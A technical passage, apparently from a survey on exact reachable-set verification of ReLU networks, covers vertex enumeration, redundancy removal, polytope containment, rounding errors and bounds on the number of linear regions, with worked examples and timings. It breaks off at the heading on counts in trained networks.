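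Each update pairs positive with negative vertices, just as Fourier–Motzkin elimination pairs lower with upper bounds. The edge test plays the same role as removing redundant inequalities does in Fourier–Motzkin elimination. *Complexity Estimates for Fourier-Motzkin Elimination* notes that most pairs are redundant and that, without a test, the list of inequalities can grow doubly exponentially.

Even with a perfect edge test, the list can be much longer during the computation than at the end. Take the 20-dimensional cube $[0,1]^{20}$ and add the inequality

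$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{20} \le \tfrac32.$$

This cuts off all of the cube's 1,048,576 vertices except the origin and the 20 points with a single coordinate equal to 1. It also creates 380 new vertices, each with one coordinate equal to 1, another equal to ½ and the rest equal to 0. The final polytope has 401 vertices, but a program that adds the long inequality last must first store more than a million.

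The same program could instead start with the long inequality and the 20 lower bounds $x_i \ge 0$, which define a simplex with 21 vertices. Adding each upper bound $x_i \le 1$ then removes one vertex and creates 20, so the list grows by 19 each time and is longest at the end, when it has 401 vertices.

A ReLU network restricts the order in which inequalities can be added. The position of a neuron's hyperplane depends on which neurons were active in earlier layers, so a method that updates vertices as it goes has to finish one layer before it starts the next. With 20 inputs, it starts with the input box's vertices, about a million of them, even if a piece ends up with 401. A program that first collects all the inequalities of a piece can add them in any order, but it loses the saving from updating vertices as it goes. It also has to find a good order, which is rarely as obvious as in this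 example.

### Reverse search

David Avis and Komei Fukuda published reverse search in 1992. It is based on the simplex method for linear programs, which starts at some vertex and moves along edges to vertices with better values until it reaches the best one. If a fixed rule chooses the next edge, there is exactly one path from each vertex to the best vertex, and these paths form a tree with the best vertex at its root.

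Reverse search explores this tree from the root. At each vertex, it checks the edges one by one and computes where the simplex rule would go from the neighboring vertex. If the rule would lead back to the current vertex, the neighbor is a child of the current vertex in the tree, and the search moves there. When a vertex has no edges left to check, the search takes one ordinary simplex step back toward the root.

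The program can therefore print each vertex without storing it. According to *Average-Case Analysis of the Double Description Method*, it does not even have to store the path it has taken. By contrast, double description needs the whole current list for its next update. Different branches of the tree are independent, so several processors can explore them at once.

For the polyhedra used to compute Voronoi diagrams, Fukuda gives a running time of $O(mdv)$ if no vertex is degenerate, where $m$ is the number of inequalities, $d$ the dimension and $v$ the number of vertices. A vertex is degenerate if more than $d$ inequalities hold with equality there. The simplex method identifies a vertex by a basis, a choice of $d$ inequalities whose boundaries meet only at that point. A degenerate vertex can have many bases, and reverse search may visit it once for each basis.

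Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026), in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, timed lrslib, the standard program for reverse search, on one core of a laptop processor. Their results show how much degeneracy matters:

| Polytope | Inequalities | Vertices | Bases visited | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-dimensional cube | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 55 |
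| 8-dimensional cross-polytope | 256 | 16 | 80,640 | 11 |
| 9-dimensional cross-polytope | 512 | 18 | 725,760 | 208 |
| 10-dimensional cross-polytope | 1,024 | 20 | 7,257,600 | 4,287 |

The program lrslib took about 78 times as long to find the 20 vertices of the 10-dimensional cross-polytope as to find a million vertices of another polytope. At every vertex of the cross-polytope, 512 inequalities hold with equality, and lrslib visits each vertex 362,880 times.

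One can make any polytope nondegenerate by shifting its inequalities slightly, but the shifts split a degenerate vertex into many ordinary ones, and the program then has to list them all. The result is also no longer exact.

This matters for tools that convert in both directions. Listing the 1,024 corners of a 10-dimensional cube from its 20 inequalities is quick. The cube's polar is the 10-dimensional cross-polytope, so recovering the inequalities from the corners is the computation in the last row of the table, which took 71 minutes. Vertex enumeration is nondegenerate only if every vertex lies on exactly $d$ facets, and facet enumeration only if every facet has exactly $d$ vertices. In three or more dimensions, only simplices satisfy both conditions, so a round trip on any other polytope includes at least one degenerate conversion. The effect is small in five dimensions, since the cross-polytope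 there has only 240 bases.

### The greatest possible number of vertices

Peter McMullen proved in 1970 that a $d$-dimensional polytope with $m$ facets has at most

$$\binom{m - \lfloor (d+1)/2 \rfloor}{m-d} + \binom{m - \lfloor (d+2)/2 \rfloor}{m-d}$$

vertices, a result now called the upper bound theorem. The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. The limit is exact, because the polars of cyclic polytopes (convex hulls of points on a certain curve) reach it in every dimension. It also applies if $m$ counts inequalities instead of facets, since redundant inequalities add no vertices.

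For $d = 5$, both terms equal $\binom{m-3}{2}$, so the limit is $(m-3)(m-4)$. A five-dimensional polytope with 10 facets has at most 42 vertices, while a box has 32. In an ACAS Xu network, a piece has at most 310 inequalities in input space, 10 from the box and one for each of the 300 hidden neurons. It therefore has at most $307 \times 306 = 93{,}942$ vertices. Storing five coordinates for each would take less than 4 megabytes.

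The same calculation for other numbers of inputs, always with a box and 300 neurons, gives very different results:

| Inputs | Inequalities | Vertices of the box | Greatest possible number of vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 304 | 4 | 304 |
| 3 | 306 | 8 | 608 |
| 5 | 310 | 32 | 93,942 |
| 10 | 320 | 1,024 | about 25 billion |
| 20 | 340 | 1,048,576 | about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ |

For a fixed dimension, the limit grows like $m^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$, so it is quadratic in five dimensions and has degree 10 in twenty.

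Most polytopes have far fewer vertices than the theorem allows. Fukuda reports a result on convex hulls of random points on a sphere, which also applies to the polars of those hulls. The average number of vertices of such a polar grows only in proportion to $m$, by about 32 per facet in five dimensions. At that rate, 310 facets would give roughly 10,000 vertices, about a tenth of the maximum. But in ten dimensions the rate is about 872,000 per facet. The lrslib timings also vary widely between polytopes with the same dimension and number of inequalities. The program listed the 262,144 vertices of an 18-dimensional cube, which has 36 inequalities, in 12 seconds. It took 42 minutes to list the 6,249,100 vertices of the polar of a cyclic polytope of the same size.

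With two to five inputs, a single conversion takes little computation, and repetition is the bigger problem. A network can have thousands of pieces, and an early tool might convert each of them dozens of times in every layer. With hundreds of inputs, even the input box has too many vertices to list if it is full-dimensional. The difficulty depends on the dimension of the set, however, rather than the length of the input vector. An attack on seven pixels of an image gives a box with 14 inequalities and 128 vertices in those seven coordinates.

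Verifiers for large networks usually keep conversions small or avoid them. Müller and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute the convex hull for a whole layer and work with groups of three to five neurons. Even for these groups, they use an approximate, polynomial-time version of double description, so their method does not compute exact reachable sets.

Some conversions are also unnecessary. Fukuda advises against computing a polytope's inequalities just to test whether it contains a point, because one linear program answers the question from the vertices. The same is true of the final safety check. If a piece has the vertices $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and the unsafe outputs satisfy $Gy \le g$, the two sets intersect exactly when there are non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ with

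$$\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n = 1, \qquad G(\lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_n v_n) \le g.$$

This is a linear program in the weights, so a tool that ends with vertices doesn't have to convert them.

### Cost compared with the length of the output

For a fixed dimension $d$, there is an algorithm whose worst-case running time, of order $m^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $d \ge 4$, is the best possible because the output can be that long. Fukuda considers this measure misleading, since an algorithm could take that long on every input, even those with few vertices, and still count as optimal. Like Tiwary, he prefers to ask whether the running time is polynomial in the combined length of the input and output. Reverse search meets this standard for nondegenerate polytopes.

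No known algorithm meets it for all polytopes. In *How good are convex hull algorithms?*, Avis, Bremner and Seidel (1997) examined the main classes of algorithms and argued that each handles degeneracy badly, can't control the size of its intermediate results, or both. They constructed families of polytopes that expose these weaknesses and used them to test existing programs. The cross-polytope timings above show the first weakness, and the cube with the extra inequality, which belongs to a type they call dwarfed, shows the second.

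Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) proved in *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard* that no such algorithm exists for polyhedra that may be unbounded, unless P = NP. Their proof uses a network of arrows, each with a weight. A negative circuit is a closed path along the arrows whose weights sum to less than zero. They showed that, given some of the negative circuits, it is NP-complete to decide whether there are any others. They then constructed a polyhedron with exactly one vertex for each negative circuit, so listing its vertices is at least as hard.

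The reachable sets of a ReLU network are bounded if the inputs are, and the hardness proof does not cover bounded polyhedra. Cutting an unbounded polyhedron with a distant hyperplane can make it bounded, but every edge that ran to infinity then ends in a new vertex. There may be so many new vertices that an algorithm whose running time is measured against the length of its output has time to find the original ones too. *Characterization of the vertices and extreme directions of the negative cycle polyhedron* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2008) confirms that this happens for the graphs in its version of the proof, which extends the hardness result to polyhedra whose vertices have only the coordinates 0 and 1. An efficient algorithm exists for bounded polyhedra with such vertices.

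Khachiyan and colleagues also proved that, given the inequalities of a bounded polytope and one of its faces, it is NP-hard to list only the vertices outside that face. When a neuron cuts a polytope, the active half has a facet on the activation hyperplane, so it is hard in general to list the vertices that half keeps from the original polytope without the new ones on that facet. Listing all of the half's vertices may still be easier relative to the length of the output.

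The bounded case appears to be open still. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) describes it as open, and Allamigeon and colleagues state in 2026 that a closely related question is unresolved. If a list of vertices is incomplete, one can prove this briefly by giving a missing vertex. Nobody knows whether a complete list always has a comparably short proof. An algorithm for vertex enumeration that was polynomial in the input and output would settle the matter, because running it would be such a proof. (Müller and colleagues call vertex enumeration and the convex hull problem NP-hard in general. For vertex enumeration, this is proven in the output-based sense only if the polyhedra may be unbounded.)

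Predicting the number of vertices before a conversion can also be hard. *Approximate counting of vertices of 0/1 polytopes* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this number from the inequalities, even for polytopes whose vertex coordinates are all 0 or 1. A verifier therefore has no fast and generally reliable way to determine in advance whether a conversion will produce a thousand vertices or a billion.

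### Programs and missing vertices

*Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) lists three C libraries for these conversions: cddlib for double description, lrslib for reverse search, and Qhull for a divide-and-conquer method. They run on CPUs, and lrslib can use several threads.

Rounding errors are especially dangerous in conversion because they can make a program lose a vertex, and it may then miss unsafe outputs. Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids rounding errors but is slower. The floating-point version of Fukuda's double description program is much faster than the exact version, but Fukuda warns that it may give wrong answers.

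*Novel upper bounds for Borsuk numbers from contact points and spherical partitions* (2026) combines floating-point and exact arithmetic to find the vertices of 70,914 polytopes in four dimensions and 83,712 in five, a task similar to converting the pieces of a small ReLU network. Exact double description was too slow for so many polytopes, so the paper uses Qhull to compute a candidate list of vertices for each one, then checks the list with an exact test.

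The test checks that every point on the list is a nondegenerate vertex and that every edge from it leads to another point on the list. Passing the test proves that the list is complete. If a vertex $w$ were missing, one could choose a linear function with its maximum only at $w$ and, starting from any listed vertex, follow edges along which the function increases. This path would end at $w$, which contradicts the fact that edges from listed vertices lead only to listed vertices. When the test failed, for instance because a vertex was degenerate, the computation used cddlib in exact arithmetic instead.

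Allamigeon and colleagues developed a check that also works for degenerate polytopes. For every point of a polytope, the directions in which it is the farthest point form a cone, called its normal cone. A list of points from the polytope contains all its vertices exactly when their normal cones cover every direction. The check uses the bases that lrslib has visited to divide these cones into simpler ones. It then tests whether each side of a simpler cone belongs to an even number of the simpler cones, and whether one chosen direction lies in an odd number of them. If both hold, crossing a side changes the number of cones that contain a direction by an even amount, so nearly every direction lies in an odd number of cones and no region is left uncovered.

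The compiled checker took 2% to 58% of the time lrslib needed to enumerate the vertices. For a 20-dimensional polytope with 40 inequalities and 36,425 vertices, lrslib took 10.9 seconds and the check took less than 2 seconds. Preparing the data for the check usually added less than 20% of the enumeration time, but about 40% for cubes. Allamigeon and colleagues verified most of the checker's correctness proof in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but so far they have proved the covering theorem only on paper. The check currently handles only the conversion from inequalities to vertices, and they plan to extend it to the reverse.

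## Removing redundant inequalities, points and pieces

Every operation so far leaves redundant descriptions of the reachable set. Cuts leave inequalities that other inequalities imply, Fourier–Motzkin elimination adds many more, and projections leave points that are no longer vertices. The union can also contain polytopes that lie inside others. This redundancy doesn't change the reachable set, but it adds work to every later step.

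### Testing inequalities

Row $i$ of the system $Ax \le b$ is redundant if the other rows imply it. One linear program settles this:

$$\max A_i x \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_k x \le b_k \;\;(k \ne i), \quad A_i x \le b_i + 1.$$

The row is redundant exactly when the maximum is at most $b_i$. Relaxing the row by 1 rather than removing it keeps the program bounded. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, call a row strongly redundant if the maximum is below $b_i$ and weakly redundant if it equals $b_i$.

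In the diamond example, the triangle where both neurons are active has six rows. The row $z_1 - z_2 \le 3$ is strongly redundant, since $z_1 - z_2$ never exceeds 1 on the triangle. The row $-z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ is only weakly redundant, because its line touches the triangle at (0, 1). The row $-z_1 \le 0$ is necessary, because the point (−1, 0) violates it but satisfies the other five.

Testing all $m$ rows takes $m$ linear programs, each with up to $m$ rows. *Accelerating ERM for data-driven algorithm design using output-sensitive techniques* (2022) gives the total time as $m \cdot \mathrm{LP}(d, m)$, where $\mathrm{LP}(d, m)$ is the time to solve one program with $d$ variables and $m$ rows. Deleting each redundant row as soon as it is found makes the later programs smaller.

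It isn't safe to test all rows separately and then delete every redundant one. If a list contains the same row twice, each copy is redundant because of the other, and deleting both can enlarge the polytope. In a flat polytope such duplicates can be hard to spot. Avis and Jordan give the system

$$3 + x_1 - 2x_2 = 0, \qquad x_1 \ge 0, \qquad -6 - x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 0.$$

The two inequalities look different, but adding twice the equation to the second gives the first. The remedy is to find all equations, use them to eliminate variables, and only then look for duplicates.

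We can check whether this is necessary with a single linear program that maximises $t$ subject to $A_i x + t \le b_i$ for every row. If the maximum is positive, the solution $x$ is an interior point. If it is zero, the polytope is flat, and some inequalities hold with equality at all of its points. An implementation does not have to repeat this test after each step. A hyperplane with points of the polytope on both sides cuts it into two pieces of the same dimension as the original, and Avis and Jordan prove that Fourier–Motzkin elimination creates no hidden equations if the initial list has no redundant rows and no hidden equations.

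### Clarkson's method

In 1994, Kenneth Clarkson published a method whose linear programs contain only rows already known to be necessary, plus the row under test. For inequalities, it needs an interior point $q$ and builds up a list $E$ of necessary rows, which is empty at first. It processes row $i$ as follows:

1. It maximises $A_i x$ under the rows in $E$, with row $i$ relaxed by 1. If the maximum is at most $b_i$, row $i$ is redundant, since the rows in $E$ already imply it.
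2. Otherwise, the linear program returns a point $x^*$ that violates row $i$. Among all $m$ rows, the method finds the one whose hyperplane the line from $q$ to $x^*$ meets first, and adds it to $E$.
3. If that was a different row, it tests row $i$ again.

The row in step 2 can't already be in $E$, because $x^*$ satisfies all rows in $E$. Each program therefore either discards a row or finds a necessary one, so $m$ programs are enough.

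For the same triangle, let $q = (0.25, 0.25)$ and let $E$ contain only $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. Testing $z_1 - z_2 \le 3$ may return the point (2.5, −1.5). The line from $q$ to this point first meets $z_2 = 0$, so the method adds $-z_2 \le 0$ to $E$. In the second test, the maximum of $z_1 - z_2$ is 1, so $z_1 - z_2 \le 3$ is redundant.

Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2014), in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection*, call Clarkson's method the fastest practical one. With $s$ necessary rows, its running time is of order $m \cdot \mathrm{LP}(d, s) + smd$, where the second term is the time spent following the lines. Avis and Jordan point out that Clarkson's description has a gap when a line first meets several hyperplanes at the same point. The method may then pick a redundant row, and resolving the tie can take a further search. For inequalities, choosing $q$ at random avoids ties with probability 1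 if the list has no duplicates.

Avis and Jordan compared the method with the plain one, which tests each row against all the others. Both ran on one core in exact arithmetic. (The last problem is a list of points, for which both methods have an equivalent form.)

| Problem | Dimension | Entries before | Entries after | Plain method (s) | Clarkson's method (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tsp7 | 21 | 3,447 | 3,444 | 203 | 165 |
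| ucube | 6 | 40,000 | 3,551 | 8,515 | 729 |
| ducube | 6 | 40,000 | 261 | 2,814 | 83 |
| ctype | 35 | 9,075 | 36 | 9,518 | 194 |

Clarkson's method has a greater advantage over the plain method when more of the list is redundant. On ducube, the plain method took 145 seconds even with 160 cores. Clarkson's method is harder to run in parallel, though, and Avis and Jordan knew of no public program that runs it that way.

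### Testing points

A point $v_k$ in a list is redundant if it is a weighted average of the others, that is, if there are weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

$$\sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \sum_{i \ne k} \lambda_i v_i = v_k.$$

This is again a linear program, with one variable for each of the other points. Zago and colleagues run it for every point after each hidden layer.

Setting coordinates to zero can create redundant points by moving a corner onto another corner or into the middle of a face. In the worked example of Zago and colleagues, the cuts leave eight points: the four corners of a quadrilateral and four crossing points. ReLU sends three of them to the origin. It also moves the corner (0.611, −1.749) to (0.611, 0), which lies on the segment between the origin and another of the points.

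Clarkson originally stated his method for points. If $v_k$ is not a weighted average of the corners found so far, the linear program gives a direction in which $v_k$ lies farther out than all of them. The point in the whole list that lies farthest in this direction is a new corner, unless there is a tie.

### When to clean up

In the earlier example, the list for a final piece of an ACAS Xu network grew from 10 rows to 110 through 100 cuts. If no rows were redundant, testing all of them after every cut would take about 6,000 linear programs, testing after each of the six layers about 400, and testing once at the end 110. Finding the ranges of the 300 neurons takes up to 600. Testing after each layer is therefore practical, while testing after every cut would account for most of the computation. Delaying the tests does not affect the result, because a redundant row stays redundant when later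 cuts add more rows.

A method that only solves linear programs can skip the clean-up and accept larger programs, but skipping it before a projection would be a bad idea. When Avis and Jordan eliminated one variable from the 40,000 rows of ucube, they got 396,193,328 new rows. When they started from only the 3,551 necessary rows, they got 3,134,438, of which 17,947 were necessary. Clarkson's method took more than eight days even on this shorter list.

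Redundant rows would also cause errors in Reachable Polyhedral Marching, because it moves from one linear region to the next across facets, and a redundant row usually has no facet to cross.

Redundant points need to be removed less often than redundant inequalities. A layer's map creates new redundant points only when a piece loses dimension. In an ACAS Xu network, this usually requires a layer with fewer than five active neurons. Most of the tests that Zago and colleagues run after each layer are therefore unnecessary, provided that the cuts produce only true vertices.

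When a piece does lose dimension, their method has to remove redundant points. Suppose the list contains a second copy of a corner $v$. For any other corner $w$, the midpoint of $v$ and $w$ is then also the midpoint of the copy and $w$, so it can still be formed when $v$ is left out, and the midpoint test finds no edges at $v$. The next cut then misses the crossing points on those edges, and the computed set can be too small. The redundancy test must also delete points one at a time, since each copy makes the other redundant and both could otherwise be deleted.

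### Pieces inside other pieces

In the example of the square, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) contains two of the four pieces that ExactReach passes on, the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and the point (0, 0). A program can detect this by checking that the corners of both pieces satisfy the triangle's inequalities $y_1 \ge 0$, $y_2 \ge 0$ and $y_1 + y_2 \le 1$. The end (2, 0) of the longer segment violates the third inequality, so that segment has to be kept.

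A piece that is a single point is always redundant unless it is the whole reachable set. A ReLU network is continuous, so the linear region that produces the point and any neighboring region give the same output on their shared border. The neighboring region's piece therefore contains the point.

Deleting a contained piece leaves the reachable set unchanged but discards the record of which inputs produced it. In the example, the shorter segment comes from inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, and the two remaining pieces come from inputs with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. If part of the shorter segment were unsafe, a program could still detect this after the deletion but would find only some of the unsafe inputs.

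The work needed to test whether a polytope $P$ lies inside a polytope $Q$ depends on how both are stored:

| $P$ | $Q$ | Test |
|---|---|---|
| vertices | inequalities | insert every vertex of $P$ into every inequality of $Q$ |
| inequalities | inequalities | one linear program per inequality of $Q$ |
| vertices | vertices | one linear program per vertex of $P$ |
| inequalities | vertices | coNP-complete |

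Freund and Orlin (1985), in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, proved the result in the last entry. If $P$ is not inside $Q$, any vertex of $P$ that lies outside $Q$ is a short proof of this. But no polynomial-time algorithm can decide containment in general unless P = NP.

Freund and Orlin's proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a system $Ax \le e$, where $e$ is a vector of ones, has a solution with every coordinate equal to 1 or −1. Let $P$ be the set of all solutions in the cube $[-1,1]^n$, and let $Q$ be the cross-polytope $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n| \le n - \varepsilon$, which has only $2n$ vertices. In the cube, the sum $|x_1| + \dots + |x_n|$ reaches $n$ only at the corners, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. If $P$ contains a corner, it is therefore not inside $Q$. Otherwise, all of $P$ keeps a minimum distance from the corners, and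 they compute an $\varepsilon$ small enough for $P$ to fit inside $Q$. Deciding whether $P$ is inside $Q$ would therefore decide whether the system has such a solution. The containment problem remains coNP-complete when $P$ is a cube, according to *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (2026).

*Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014) notes that the test takes polynomial time if the dimension of either polytope is fixed. The pieces of an ACAS Xu network have low dimension, so one can enumerate the vertices of $P$.

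When polytopes are stored as inequalities, a program can test whether an image lies inside another polytope before computing the projection. The image of $P$ under a map $x \mapsto Mx + c$ lies inside $Q$ exactly when, for each inequality $a \cdot y \le \beta$ of $Q$, the maximum of $a \cdot (Mx + c)$ over $P$ is at most $\beta$. Each maximum comes from a linear program over the inequalities of $P$, so the test does not need those of the image. The stepReLU method projects the inactive half first and then deletes it if the active half contains it. If it tested first, it would avoid the projection whenever the test succeeds. For the first cut of the diamond, the active half has the inequalities $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$, $z_1 - z_2 \le 3$ and $z_1 \ge 0$. Setting $z_1$ to zero satisfies the third and reduces the first two to $-3 \le z_2 \le 1$, which holds on the whole inactive half. The method could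 therefore delete that half without eliminating a variable.

stepReLU compares only the two halves of one cut. Comparing all pieces is more work, since 345 pieces form 118,680 ordered pairs. Affine hulls rule out most pairs in wide layers, because $P$ can lie inside $Q$ only if the affine hull of $P$ lies inside that of $Q$. Two five-dimensional pieces in a 50-dimensional layer usually have different affine hulls, so neither can contain the other.

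### Pieces covered by several others

A piece can also be redundant because several others together cover it. If the example also included the segment from (1, 0) to (3, 0), that segment and the triangle would together cover the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), although neither contains it alone.

Testing whether a polytope is covered by a union of others is hard even if all of them are boxes given by inequalities. Suppose a logical formula consists of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and each variable is a coordinate of the cube $[0,1]^n$, where values above ½ mean true. Each clause is false on a box, which for this example is given by $a \le ½$, $b \le ½$, $c \ge ½$. These boxes cover the cube exactly when every assignment makes some clause false, so a covering test also decides whether the formula has a solution.

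One could instead merge several pieces into one polytope, but this is exact only if their union is convex. Elbassioni and Tiwary show in *On a Cone Covering Problem* that deciding whether the union is convex is coNP-complete.

The direct way to test whether the other pieces cover $P$ is to subtract them from $P$ one by one. Subtracting a piece with $m$ inequalities can leave up to $m$ parts, each violating a different inequality. The next subtraction can split every part again, so subtracting $k$ pieces can leave up to $m^k$ parts. TuLiP's *Source code for polytope.polytope* lists a function for computing such differences among those adapted from MPT, the library which ExactReach and stepReLU use. A verifier can skip this test and remain exact, because keeping a covered piece only adds work.

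### Rounding and tolerances

The tests for emptiness, flatness and redundancy all compare a number with a limit. In floating-point arithmetic, the number has a small rounding error, so programs compare it with the limit plus or minus a tolerance. "Exact" in papers on reachable sets therefore usually means that the method would be exact without rounding errors.

If a program deletes a necessary inequality, the piece becomes too large, which can cause a false alarm but can't make the program miss an unsafe output. If it deletes a true corner, the piece becomes too small, and the program may miss unsafe outputs. If it wrongly treats a part as empty, it loses the whole part, whether it stores inequalities or corners. Keeping a redundant entry doesn't change the piece, but it adds work and can cause errors in a later step that requires a list without redundant entries, such as the edge test of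 Zago and colleagues.

Sotoudeh and Thakur argue that rounding errors do less harm when polytopes are represented by vertices. An error in a vertex moves that vertex slightly, whereas an error in a hyperplane's direction puts the hyperplane farther from its true position the farther one goes along it. They conclude that errors in inequalities can multiply through a network's layers until the method becomes infeasible.

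The growing error is less serious for a polytope near the origin. If a program stores the row $z_2 \le 0$ as $z_2 \le 10^{-6} z_1$, the boundary is off by 1 at $z_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$, but by at most a millionth on a polytope where $z_1$ stays between −1 and 1. The error is a problem when a polytope lies far from the origin compared with its size, but one can then move the origin closer to the polytope.

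Nearly parallel hyperplanes can magnify small errors in both halfspace and vertex methods, so they support their argument less than it may seem. The lines $z_2 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0.001(1 - z_1)$ meet at (1, 0). Adding a millionth to the right-hand side of the second equation moves the meeting point to (1.001, 0), a thousand times as far. A vertex method also has to compute this point. If an edge runs from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and the neuron's input is $0.001(1 - z_1)$, adding a millionth to the input at both ends moves the point where the input is zero by the same 0.001.

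In either form, such an error usually matters little for ReLU. Between the true and computed crossing points, the neuron's input is at most a millionth away from zero, so treating the neuron as active instead of inactive changes its output by at most a millionth. Later weights can magnify this error, like any other.

Their argument is strongest for flat polytopes. If a program stores an equation as two opposite inequalities and calculates them separately, $x_1 = 1/3$ may become $x_1 \le 0.3333$ and $x_1 \ge 0.3334$, which makes the polytope empty. Rounding the corners of a triangle still gives a triangle, in any number of dimensions. The four rounded corners of a square may no longer lie in one plane, but the thin tetrahedron they form is still close to the square. Since pieces in wide layers are usually flat, vertices are the safer choice there, unless a program that uses inequalities stores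 the equations separately. Although errors in vertices are easy to interpret, a vertex that moves inwards still leaves out real outputs.

### Rational arithmetic

The libraries lrslib and cddlib can calculate with rational numbers instead of floating-point numbers, and Avis and Jordan did so in all their tests. Sotoudeh and Thakur use floating-point numbers in their tool SyReNN for speed. They suggest that users who need an exact result switch to rational numbers or check the floating-point result afterwards with multiple-precision numbers.

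Fractions become long in deep networks. If each weight of an ACAS Xu network is a 24-bit fraction, the coefficients of a neuron's hyperplane in input space can have about 170 bits by the sixth layer, because each layer multiplies by another weight and adds up 50 terms. A vertex in five dimensions is the solution of five such equations, so its numerators and denominators can have almost 900 bits, while a double-precision number has 64. Exact redundancy removal can be fast when the numbers stay short. On ducube, for example, Clarkson's method took about 2 milliseconds per row.

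A confirmation pass takes much less exact arithmetic than solving every linear program with fractions. Fukuda and colleagues show that, in a full-dimensional system with $d$ variables, the signs of $d + 1$ numbers are enough to prove that a row is redundant. In the triangle, for instance,

$$1 + z_1 - z_2 = 0 + 1 \cdot (1 - z_1 - z_2) + 2 \cdot z_1.$$

The row $-z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ is redundant because it is the sum of $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ and twice $-z_1 \le 0$, two other inequalities that hold on the triangle. In general, a floating-point program can find which $d$ rows to combine. Exact arithmetic is then needed only to solve a small system of equations for the multipliers and to check that they, and the constant left over on the right-hand side, are non-negative. A similar proof shows that a polytope is empty, using non-negative multipliers that combine its inequalities into $0 \le -1$. This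 check matters because wrongly declaring a polytope empty can hide an unsafe output.

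## How many pieces there are and how large each one is

The total cost of an exact method is roughly the number of pieces times the cost of each one. The choice between inequalities and vertices changes only the second factor. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, give a worst-case cost of this form for a program that lists a network's linear regions. With $L$ layers, $M$ regions, $m$ hyperplanes and $d$ inputs, finding the regions takes time of order

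$$L \cdot M \cdot m^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}.$$

The last factor is the computation needed to convert a region's inequalities to vertices. With an algorithm that solves linear programs instead, this factor would be different but $M$ would be the same.

### Regions from one layer

Let $r(n,d)$ be the greatest number of regions into which $n$ hyperplanes can divide $d$-dimensional space, and add the hyperplanes one at a time. The last one is itself a space of dimension $d-1$, and the other $n-1$ hyperplanes divide it into at most $r(n-1,d-1)$ parts. Each part splits one existing region in two, so

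$$r(n,d) = r(n-1,d) + r(n-1,d-1).$$

Since $r(0,d) = r(n,0) = 1$, the rule behind Pascal's triangle gives

$$r(n,d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}.$$

For the seven neurons and three inputs of the ExactReach experiment, the maximum is 1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64 pieces, half of the 128 activation patterns. Hyperplanes in general position reach this maximum. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) attributes the formula to Zaslavsky (1975).

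The number of inputs matters far more than the number of neurons suggests. For a layer of 50 neurons, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Greatest number of regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 7 | about 118 million |
| 10 | about 13 billion |
| 50 or more | $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$ |

An attack on seven pixels of an image belongs in the third row, since $d$ is the dimension of the input set.

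A small input set reduces the number further. The term $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the intersections of $i$ hyperplanes, and only those that reach the interior of a convex input set add a region. In the example, both activation lines cut the square $[-1,1]^2$ and meet inside it, which gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions. Only the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$ cuts the smaller square $[-\frac14,\frac14]^2$, which gives two regions. If only 10 of a layer's 50 hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional input set, they produce at most 638 regions instead of 2.4 million.

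### Several layers

On one region of the earlier layers, the next layer again acts as a set of hyperplanes, so one can apply the formula inside each region and multiply. Serra and colleagues credit this product to Montúfar (2017):

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{j=0}^{d_l} \binom{n_l}{j}, \qquad d_l = \min(d, n_1, \dots, n_l),$$

where $n_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$. An earlier bound by Montúfar and colleagues (2014) simply allowed one region for each activation pattern. For an ACAS Xu network, with its 300 hidden neurons, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The product gives about $1.8 \times 10^{38}$.

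Serra and colleagues lower the bound by keeping track of dimension. Regions with few active neurons lose dimensions, so later layers can't divide them as finely. Their bound is

$$\sum_{(j_1,\dots,j_L)} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \binom{n_l}{j_l}, \qquad 0 \le j_l \le \min(d,\; n_1 - j_1,\; \dots,\; n_{l-1} - j_{l-1},\; n_l).$$

If every layer has at least twice as many neurons as the network has inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the new limits on $j_l$ have no effect and the two bounds are equal. The refinement matters when layers are narrow and there are many inputs. For example, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 5 and then 17 neurons, the refined bound is 35,443, compared with 300,864 from the product. Swapping the two layers raises the refined bound to 4,185,195, because a wider first layer preserves more dimensions.

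Serra and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST digits for each way of splitting 22 neurons between two layers. They used a mixed-integer program to count every region in the box of valid images. The actual counts had the same asymmetry between narrow and wide first layers.

Serra and colleagues also construct networks with many regions, extending a construction by Montúfar and colleagues (2014). Their result shows that some choice of weights for the ACAS Xu layer sizes produces at least $2.6 \times 10^{32}$ regions, so a better proof could not lower the worst-case bound to a practical size.

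### Counts in trained networks

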